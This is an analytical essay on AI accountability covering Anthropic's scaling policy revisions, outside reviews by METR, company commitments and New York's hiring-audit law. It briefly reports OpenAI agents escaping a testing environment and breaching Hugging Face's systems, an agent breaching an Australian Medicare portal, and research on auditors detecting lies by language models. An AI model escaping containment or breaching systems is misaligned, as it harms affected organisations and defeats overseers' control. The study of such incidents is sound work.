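Microsoft's accountability principle states only that people should be accountable for AI systems. It never promised an appeal, so the standard doesn't show that Microsoft dropped one. The standard is better evidence that a company can keep accountability, and even make it far more detailed, while leaving it almost entirely internal. Microsoft also leaves its fairness goals to its own teams to apply and check, so this weakness is not unique to accountability.

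### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed in nearly the opposite way to what critics would expect. The company, which makes the Claude models, introduced the policy in 2023 to manage catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The policy originally matched each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards.

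Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to pause training sufficiently capable models if it could not yet secure them properly. Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay development or release only if it clearly leads its competitors in developing a highly capable model, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched.

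Anthropic has amended its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times since. The table compares version 2.2 with version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Commitment | May 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing when safeguards aren't ready | Required, with an exception for competitors' actions | Required only in the two situations above | Narrowed |
| Security against theft by the most capable states | Required before the most advanced models | Recommended for the whole industry | Now optional |
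| Public reports on risk | Summaries when a model is released | A full report every three to six months, covering some internal models too | Strengthened |
| Outside review of risk assessments | Anthropic asks outside experts for input | Required in some cases, with published findings in most of them | Strengthened |
| Outside check that Anthropic followed its procedures | About once a year | About once a year | Kept |
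| Notice to the US government | When a model needs stronger protection than the basic level | Not included | Removed |
| Public information about reported breaches of the policy | Released periodically | Anthropic "may" announce serious, confirmed breaches | Now optional |

Safety restrictions weakened while reporting and outside review mostly grew, which is good evidence against the claim that companies always drop external accountability first. Under Anthropic's rules, outside reviewers receive a nearly complete version of the report, cannot have a financial interest in the company, and can publish their criticisms as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

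The two losses in accountability are smaller but real. The notice to the US government had already served much of its purpose, since Anthropic had given its models stronger protections in 2025. California's SB 53 also now requires companies to send the state some of the same kind of information. Nothing comparable replaced the promise to publish information about reported breaches, although the new risk reports must discuss important changes in how Anthropic manages risk.

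The new requirement for outside review is also narrow. It applies automatically only when a report is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions and the model it covers could dramatically speed up AI research. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review and required the trust to approve the reviewers. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board. The trust is less independent than a regulator because Anthropic created it, but it doesn't answer to the managers who write the reports.

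Losing the commitment to pause also affects accountability. Anthropic now has to explain itself more often, but it is less certain to face consequences if its explanation is bad. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would once have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. They doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would have the same effect.

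Williams and Freund nevertheless became more positive about the change as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also take seriously the argument that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

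### Outside review in practice

Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, and METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed it soon after. Anthropic's policy did not require the review, because the company had not found the model capable enough to trigger that requirement.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied mainly on a survey asking 16 employees how likely the model was to become able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer they could choose was "<50% chance", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it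 was 45%.

Five employees had initially chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly said that it didn't. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, and prepared a second version of its review assuming it would.

This review comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense. An outside body saw confidential evidence, asked questions and published an unfavourable judgement, and the company was expected to change its account. The weak point was that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It did not use the veto or redact anything, and METR wants the company to be able only to redact in future.

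METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and one of those risks turned out to be worse than Anthropic had thought. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company disclosed in its next report, in August, that filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access.

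Anthropic searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but raised its estimate of the February risk from very low to low. It admitted that the earlier report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. An outside reviewer working from that report might have missed the problem too. In a separate incident on the same platforms, contractors gained unauthorised access to models, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip.

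The trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so by the time it was published. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) recommended that the trust request one next time at the latest. Anthropic had one of its models review a draft, with access to internal messages and documents, and published the model's criticisms. One was that the company had fully redacted an important incident that it could have described in general terms. Publishing the criticisms was candid, but a model that Anthropic trains and runs is not an independent reviewer.

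Outside scrutiny has also grown at other companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how the companies used them. No American state had yet enacted a law requiring independent audits of such companies.

A company can still choose which outsiders to answer. According to a letter published by the office of Rep. Casar, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, Anthropic would not give members of Congress information they had requested about three incidents, though it had agreed to work with METR on an independent review of them. METR can judge the company's conduct in more technical depth than most politicians could, but it isn't elected and can't issue a subpoena.

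### Sixteen companies' promises to the White House

Case studies of three companies could easily mislead, so it helps to compare how a larger group treated the same promises. Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them.

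Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%, having signed about a year after most of the others.

The table ranks the results most relevant to accountability alongside some others. The score for a whole commitment is the average across companies, and the score for a single indicator is the share of companies that met it.

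| Promise | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting what models can do | Indicator | 100% |
| Joining a forum for sharing information | Indicator | 100% |
| Marking or tracing AI-generated content | Commitment | 92.2% |
| Sharing information with other companies | Indicator | 56.3% |
| Encouraging outsiders to report flaws | Commitment | 34.4% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Commitment | 17% |
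| Sharing non-public information with the government | Indicator | 12.5% |
| Empowering internal trust and safety teams | Indicator | 12.5% |

The worst-kept commitment concerned security. Model weights are the files that someone would need to steal in order to run a company's model, and 11 of the 16 companies published no adequate evidence of how they protected them. (The study also gives the average for this commitment as 22.9%, but that is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none of the other five met all three indicators.)

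Companies also scored low on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, mainly by paying rewards, and half of them scored zero. This partly supports the critics, but companies did no better on internal accountability than on accountability to the government. Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

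Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, but the companies had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting. A company might protect its model weights well and have good reason to keep the details secret. Secrecy is harder to justify for rewards, because outsiders have to know about a reward before they can claim it. The high score for marking content is also inflated. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically got full marks for it, while the eight that do make them averaged 83.9%.

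None of the eight commitments included an appeal or compensation for affected people, so the study cannot show whether companies would have kept such a promise. The White House also did not create a way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making future commitments publish a report, perhaps six months later, on what they did to keep each one.

An earlier check by MIT Technology Review, which Wang and colleagues summarise, found a similar pattern among the first companies to sign. It found more evidence of progress on technical measures, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour and watermarking their output, than on sharing information, reporting publicly and letting outsiders report problems.

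### Scorecards that include redress

The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closer to measuring what companies offer to affected people. Researchers at Stanford and other universities use it to score AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. In the first edition, in 2023, ten developers averaged 67% on the protection of user data and 63% on basic facts about their models. They averaged 11% on impact, a group of indicators that includes whom the model affects and whether the developer has a way to redress harm.

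Accountability to affected people therefore scored close to the bottom, but so did some other topics. The developers averaged only 17% for transparency about both the computing power they used and the workers who prepared their data. In the December 2025 edition, the average total score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, partly because the researchers had changed the indicators and added new companies. Companies remained most secretive about their training data, their computing power and what happened after release. They conceal commercially sensitive information about as thoroughly as harm, so the low scores on impact may reflect a general preference for secrecy more than a particular dislike of redress.

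Ranking Digital Rights, which has scored technology and telecommunications companies since 2015, has a separate indicator for remedy. The indicator belongs to its governance category, along with those for management oversight and impact assessments, so a company can score well on governance overall despite a weak complaints procedure.

UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation survey a wider range of companies, including many that use AI but don't develop it. These companies matter more to the refused applicant, since a bank turned her down. But like the other scorecards, a survey of what companies disclose cannot show whether an appeal process works when someone uses it.

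### Three months without notice

Outsiders often can't demand an explanation until they learn that something has happened. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's AI agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the Australian government did not find out until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

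Prompt notice would have let the Australian government examine the portal's records, fix the weakness and decide whether to warn anyone. For about three months, the government could not act on what OpenAI knew. If OpenAI discovered the breach late, part of the delay was a failure of monitoring rather than disclosure, but the result for the government was the same.

OpenAI, the highest-scoring company in the White House study, was one of the two credited with sharing information with the government. It earned that credit through an agreement that gave a US government institute access to its models for testing. Such an agreement does not help an Australian agency, and neither did Anthropic's former promise of notice, which covered only the US government.

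The reporting deadlines in the new American laws might not have helped Australia either, because those reports go to state authorities and cover only certain serious incidents. To be useful, a company's promise would have to commit it to notifying the organisation whose system was affected, within a deadline counted from when the company discovers the problem.

### The case for internal programmes

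Companies can reasonably defend keeping so much accountability in-house. Engineers cannot do much with a one-sentence principle, and Microsoft presented its standard as a remedy for the high-level principles that had dominated the field. Microsoft's central oversight process also takes place before release, the advantage Raji and colleagues saw in internal audits.

Internal programmes can also prepare a company for outside rules. Microsoft says in its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) that investing early in its programme made it readier for regulations such as the EU's AI Act. This is plausible, because a company that already keeps impact assessments and test results can show them to a regulator. It also fits the interviews in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, where the prospect of regulation strengthened the ethics staff. But internal accountability can't fully replace an external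 forum if it draws its strength from one.

Anthropic's reporting on its own compliance shows both honest self-criticism and its limits. In October 2024 the company listed several ways it had fallen short of its own policy, including finishing a round of safety tests three days after the three-month interval ended (Anthropic, 2026). It explained that the extra time had improved the tests, and extended the interval to six months. Rushing may well make tests worse, and a regulator might have agreed to the same change, but Anthropic made the decision itself after missing its own deadline.

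The same problem affected the commitment to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". People who had relied on that impression could criticise the company, but they had no vote on the change. Under both versions, Anthropic's board can amend the policy after consulting the trust, as long as the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect.

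## What required audits achieve

A company can't amend a law requiring an outside audit as it can its own policy, but it may still be able to decide that the law doesn't apply to it, or publish an audit from which the public learns very little. New York City's Local Law 144, on hiring software, is the best test of whether such a requirement holds anyone to account, because it has applied since July 2023 and both researchers and state officials have examined the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

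The law covers "automated employment decision tools", software that scores, ranks or sorts people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can fine violators $500 to $1,500 a day.

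Candidates get little from the law directly. They can ask for a different assessment, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. A rejected candidate gets no appeal and no compensation.

### How the rules narrowed the law

The statute applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The department postponed the law's start twice while it wrote the rules, which define that phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

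The law applies if an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in its hiring decision, an interview 30% and a written test 30%. It no longer applies if the employer changes the weights to a third each, although the same software still helps decide who gets the job. Applicants cannot see the weights.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024), which draws on interviews with auditors and other experts, attributes the narrowing to lobbying by large employers and software vendors. It also reports that lobbying moved the audit duty from vendors to employers. Wright and colleagues give a more innocent reason for the move: a city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. Both explanations of the move may be right. But the limits of a city's powers don't explain the rule about weights, so the definition is better evidence that those the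 law would bind helped to weaken it.

The audit required by Local Law 144 is itself the bias test, so the narrowing reduced the reach of the bias test and the outside check equally. The law is therefore not evidence that accountability weakened before fairness, though it can show how much a surviving audit requirement achieves.

### Working out an impact ratio

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60.

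American regulators have long used the four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination. To reach 0.80, the tool would have to advance 40 of the women. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish the 0.60 and keep using the tool.

A rejected applicant could still use the figure as evidence under general discrimination laws. That gives employers, especially those with the worst results, a reason to break the law and keep the figure secret. Wright and colleagues calculate that a fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. Someone with experience at a software vendor told the Ada Lovelace Institute that "everybody is scared" of publishing a ratio below 0.8.

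### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students, acting as job seekers, searched for the required audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright and colleagues then checked the students' findings, wrote to the employers, and ended up with 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

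A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may have put the report somewhere that even trained searchers couldn't find it, and it can lawfully send the notice by email or post. But it may also never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it chose not to publish. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell lawful silence from a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

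So the 18 reports do not show a compliance rate of 5%. The sample also came mainly from employers that had hired recent Cornell graduates, and these employers tend to offer professional jobs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's comparison of about 20 published audits with roughly 200,000 employers in the city is even harder to interpret, because many small businesses probably hire without this kind of software.

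But this uncertainty is itself a failure of accountability. Nobody can demand that an employer explain a missing audit without knowing whether the law required one. The law lets the employer decide this, and nobody has a formal way to challenge the decision.

One company told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York. The law had changed the company's behaviour, but whether applicants benefited depends on how biased its human recruiters are, and the law does not require anyone to measure that bias.

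### What auditors ran into

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the law's rules don't settle how an auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Practising auditors filled some of these gaps themselves. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), based partly on its authors' own auditing work, sets out explicit criteria for deciding whether a system meets the law's requirements. The audit requirement gave auditors a reason to develop standards, which counts against the argument that lawmakers must wait for mature standards before requiring audits.

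Auditors had more trouble getting data. They told the Ada Lovelace Institute that many employers had no record of applicants' sex or ethnicity, and that some employers thought this meant they could not be biased. One employer assumed that half its applicants were women. Some auditors guessed sex and ethnicity from people's names, which the rules prohibit. Vendors often held the records an auditor needed, but the law placed no duty on vendors, and one auditor said they had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data.

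Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. In the auditors' experience, many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths guideline, which calls for impact ratios of at least 0.8. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below that level. Employers may be publishing good results and hiding bad ones, although the figures alone can't prove it. Before the study began, at least one employer had removed a report that showed low ratios for two groups.

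The auditors saw some benefits in the law, which gave them a standard test and prompted some companies to take wider precautions. The institute nevertheless concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer.

### Inside 116 published audits

Readers may also learn little about an employer from the audit it posted. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year collecting 44 reports, which contained 116 audits of particular tools and positions. They found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits.

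The 53% is much higher than the earlier finding of nine low ratios in 386, partly because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. An audit can contain dozens of ratios, covering each sex, each race and each combination of the two, and a single low one puts the whole audit in the 53%. The later study also covered more tools. Employers do sometimes publish unflattering results, even if others hide them.

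The larger problem is that an audit can follow the rules and still miss a disparity in who gets selected. For tools that give scores, the rules require auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, a ratio of 0.33.

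Missing information causes a similar problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or race, and the auditors left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change a ratio. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.80, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 40 out of 150, or 27%, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. It would rise to 1.20 if they were all women whom the tool advanced.

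On that extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could fall below 0.8. The figure drops to 28% on the more believable assumption that the missing applicants resemble the known ones in sex and race. Even then, the ratios remain quite uncertain.

Some audits had even less connection with hiring. The rules allow an employer to rely on data pooled from other employers that use the same tool, so its audit may contain little or no information about its own applicants. If there isn't enough historical data, the auditor can use "test data" instead. About 16% of the reports did so, and in at least one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit couldn't detect bias in the tool.

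Readers would struggle to notice these weaknesses. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone. A vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias. Shortly after the law took effect, news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software wasn't sexist or racist, which the law did not require.

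### The state checks the city

A weak law can work better if the agency in charge looks for violations and corrects bad audits. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective".

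The city relied mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data used and where the company had posted the results. These were not proven violations, and several may have concerned the same company, but the difference is too large for a few borderline cases to explain. The department had access to experts in the city's technology office but mostly didn't consult them.

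All 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published an audit. The Comptroller's comparison therefore covers only employers that had made some effort to comply, and can't be used to estimate how many ignored the law by using a tool and publishing nothing.

In its reply, the department said it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and cited limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. It declined to find out why so few people complained, to set up ways of finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the problems the Comptroller had identified. This is a poor reply, because a department that doesn't receive most complaints and doesn't search for silent employers is unlikely to see widespread violations, whether or not they exist.

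Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells these audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings agrees with DLA Piper's. The causes of the weak enforcement are less clear. One person with experience at a vendor told the Ada Lovelace Institute that the city administration wanted to be friendly to business. A small budget and a lack of technical staff would make enforcement about as weak even without that motive.

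Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes a Connecticut law, due to take effect in October 2027, that is partly based on New York City's Local Law 144 but leaves out the bias audit. Employers will have to give notice when they use a hiring tool, and courts may consider whether they tested it for bias. Earlier versions of the bill also required giving people the main reasons for a decision against them, but legislators dropped that requirement. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, a question that more than two years of required audits had not answered.

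### Europe's largest platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act avoids several of these faults. It requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission names the companies that qualify, so the public can tell whether a missing report is lawful. The table compares the two laws on the features that most affect whether an audit has consequences.

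| Feature | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their tool | The Commission names the platforms |
| Independence | The auditor can't have a financial interest in the employer | The auditor also can't have sold the platform related services in the year before |
| Access | The law gives auditors no specific right to data | The platform must give the auditor all relevant data and access to its premises |
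| Criteria | Impact ratios by sex and race, with no pass mark | Whether the platform meets its legal duties, including those on systemic risks |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's own website | The report, with confidential parts removed |
| Duty to act | None | The platform must adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain in writing why not |

The first of these audit reports appeared in late 2024. Most of the auditors were large accounting firms, and some reports contained negative conclusions about particular duties. Platforms must respond to negative conclusions, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the act. On paper, this is much closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than an impact ratio that no one has to explain.

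The European audits have weaknesses too. The platform still chooses and pays the auditor. The duty to assess and reduce "systemic" risks is also vague. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that researchers have found it unclear when a risk becomes systemic, so an auditor may be able to do little more than check that the platform followed a sensible process. A public report doesn't directly help a user whose account the platform wrongly closed, although other parts of the act provide for complaints and appeals.

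### Audits as rituals

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the British accounting professor Michael Power, is the best-known general account of how audits lose their force. Audits had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Power argued that auditors, who can't inspect everything, increasingly check an organisation's own control systems instead of its work. The organisation responds by producing records that are easy to check. The audit certificate reassures outsiders, who then ask fewer questions, even though the audit may have revealed little about the quality of the work. When a scandal exposes a failed audit, people usually demand more auditing.

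Meyer and Rowan argued that inspection threatens a decoupled organisation, meaning one whose practice doesn't match its policy. Power goes further and argues that the inspection can become part of the organisation's display.

AstraZeneca's auditors read documents and tested no models, which shows how easily an audit can shift its focus to an organisation's procedures. Local Law 144 fits the argument less well because its audits measure outcomes. But calculating an impact ratio from random scores is almost purely a ritual, and vendors who claim freedom from bias offer the kind of comfort that Power described.

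Defenders of AI audits reply that three years of hiring audits is a short period, because financial auditing also took a long time to become useful. In the 1930s the United States began requiring public companies to have their accounts audited. In 1938 investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company with audited accounts, had reported large amounts of inventory that didn't exist. Auditors then had to start checking inventory themselves. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies.

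Brundage and colleagues treat financial auditing as a model because it shows that outsiders can review highly sensitive information under professional rules. They also treat it as a warning, because auditors still have conflicts of interest and the public expects an audit to rule out fraud, which auditors do not promise.

The comparison with financial audits supports patience only where somebody acts on failures. Financial audits improved because regulators and legislators responded to scandals with new duties, and because investors who lost money could demand better. Job applicants have much less influence, and most never learn that a tool rejected them. New York's department learned of 17 potential problems and declined to investigate them all. If officials respond to failures this way, another decade of audits may bring little improvement.

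### Independence and pay

Even a well-enforced audit law depends on auditors being willing to report bad news about the company that pays them. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

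The experiment didn't involve AI, but it is better evidence than anything from New York because it compared auditors working under different rules. It also shows that an audit can change what a company does, not only what it reports.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of leading AI companies disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Assigning auditors to companies at random would go further, but the audit law that Illinois passed in 2026 lets each company choose its auditor.

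### How much access an auditor needs

Companies often resist giving auditors access to the inside of a model, to protect trade secrets. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much that access helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks, and varied how much of the audited model each auditor could see, how many of the model's answers it received and how much computing capacity it had.

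The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. For all but the smallest auditing networks, giving the auditor 100 answers instead of 4 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Letting the auditor see the model's internal workings reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense, because the gap can be estimated from the model's answers.

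Access mattered far more when the developer might cheat. In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's question with the model's response to a different question. An auditor that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers detected this no better than chance, however many answers it had. It did better as it saw more of the model's internal layers.

The third task was to detect lies by language models. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditors on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. With 3,000 conversations and no view of the model's internal layers, auditors averaged 0.90. With only 100 conversations and a view of one layer, they averaged 0.92, so seeing one layer more than made up for having one-thirtieth of the data. But auditors trained on one kind of lie averaged only 0.67 on other kinds, even with full access and all the data.

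These were simulations, and most of the audited models were tiny. Still, the results suggest that lawmakers should decide what an audit is for before they argue about access. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws give auditors deeper access to hiring tools. Complete and accurate records of applicants would probably help more with measuring bias, and New York's auditors had the most trouble getting those records. Deeper access would become important if a vendor had reason to tamper with the records.

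METR's August 2026 investigation of OpenAI shows how tightly a company can limit an outside review. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe METR's review as the only external investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach, so even this limited review went beyond what the law required.

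### Criteria, publication and a duty to act

Even when the auditor has full access, an audit is useful only if it measures something that matters. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to set their own measures, instead of only confirming results on tests the company picked. In New York, that would let an auditor use the employer's actual cut-off score instead of the median.

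They also propose four "assurance levels" to show how far readers can trust an audit. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Labeling audits this way would narrow the gap between what an audit establishes and what the public believes it establishes, provided companies didn't advertise the lowest level as though it were the highest.

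Audit laws also need rules for publication, because some employers and auditors in New York posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old one. Gerchick and colleagues found a second-year report for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. They recommend a public register, a standard format and a duty to keep past audits available. With a register, the city could have asked the employers behind the other 12 reports whether they had stopped using the tool or only stopped having it audited.

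AI systems also change more often than annual reports come out. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and each audit to lapse when those conditions change. A hiring tool that passed in January might need a new audit in March if the vendor replaced the model.

None of this obliges anyone to fix the problems an audit finds. *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability*, a 2024 review by Abeba Birhane and co-authors, examined audit work by academics, journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only some of it led to accountability. Developers don't necessarily respond to a critical audit by repairing or withdrawing the system, or by compensating anyone. Few of the audit tools that Ojewale and colleagues catalogued help auditors press for such changes.

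The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes the strictest remedy: barring a hiring tool from sale until it meets a set standard and removing it if it later fails. The standard would have to allow for small samples, because chance can push a ratio below 0.8 when there are few applicants. A milder rule could require an employer with a low ratio to investigate, publish its explanation, and either change the tool or justify keeping it, so that the regulator could judge the employer's response.

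A Dutch case shows what can follow when an institution accepts an audit's findings. From 2012 to 2023, the agency that pays student grants used an algorithm to help choose which students to investigate for fraud. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) discusses an audit of that algorithm. Investigations found that the agency had disproportionately checked students with a migration background. The government apologised and in 2024 set aside €61 million to repay students the agency had penalised. Local Law 144 would not have required any of those steps after the audit.
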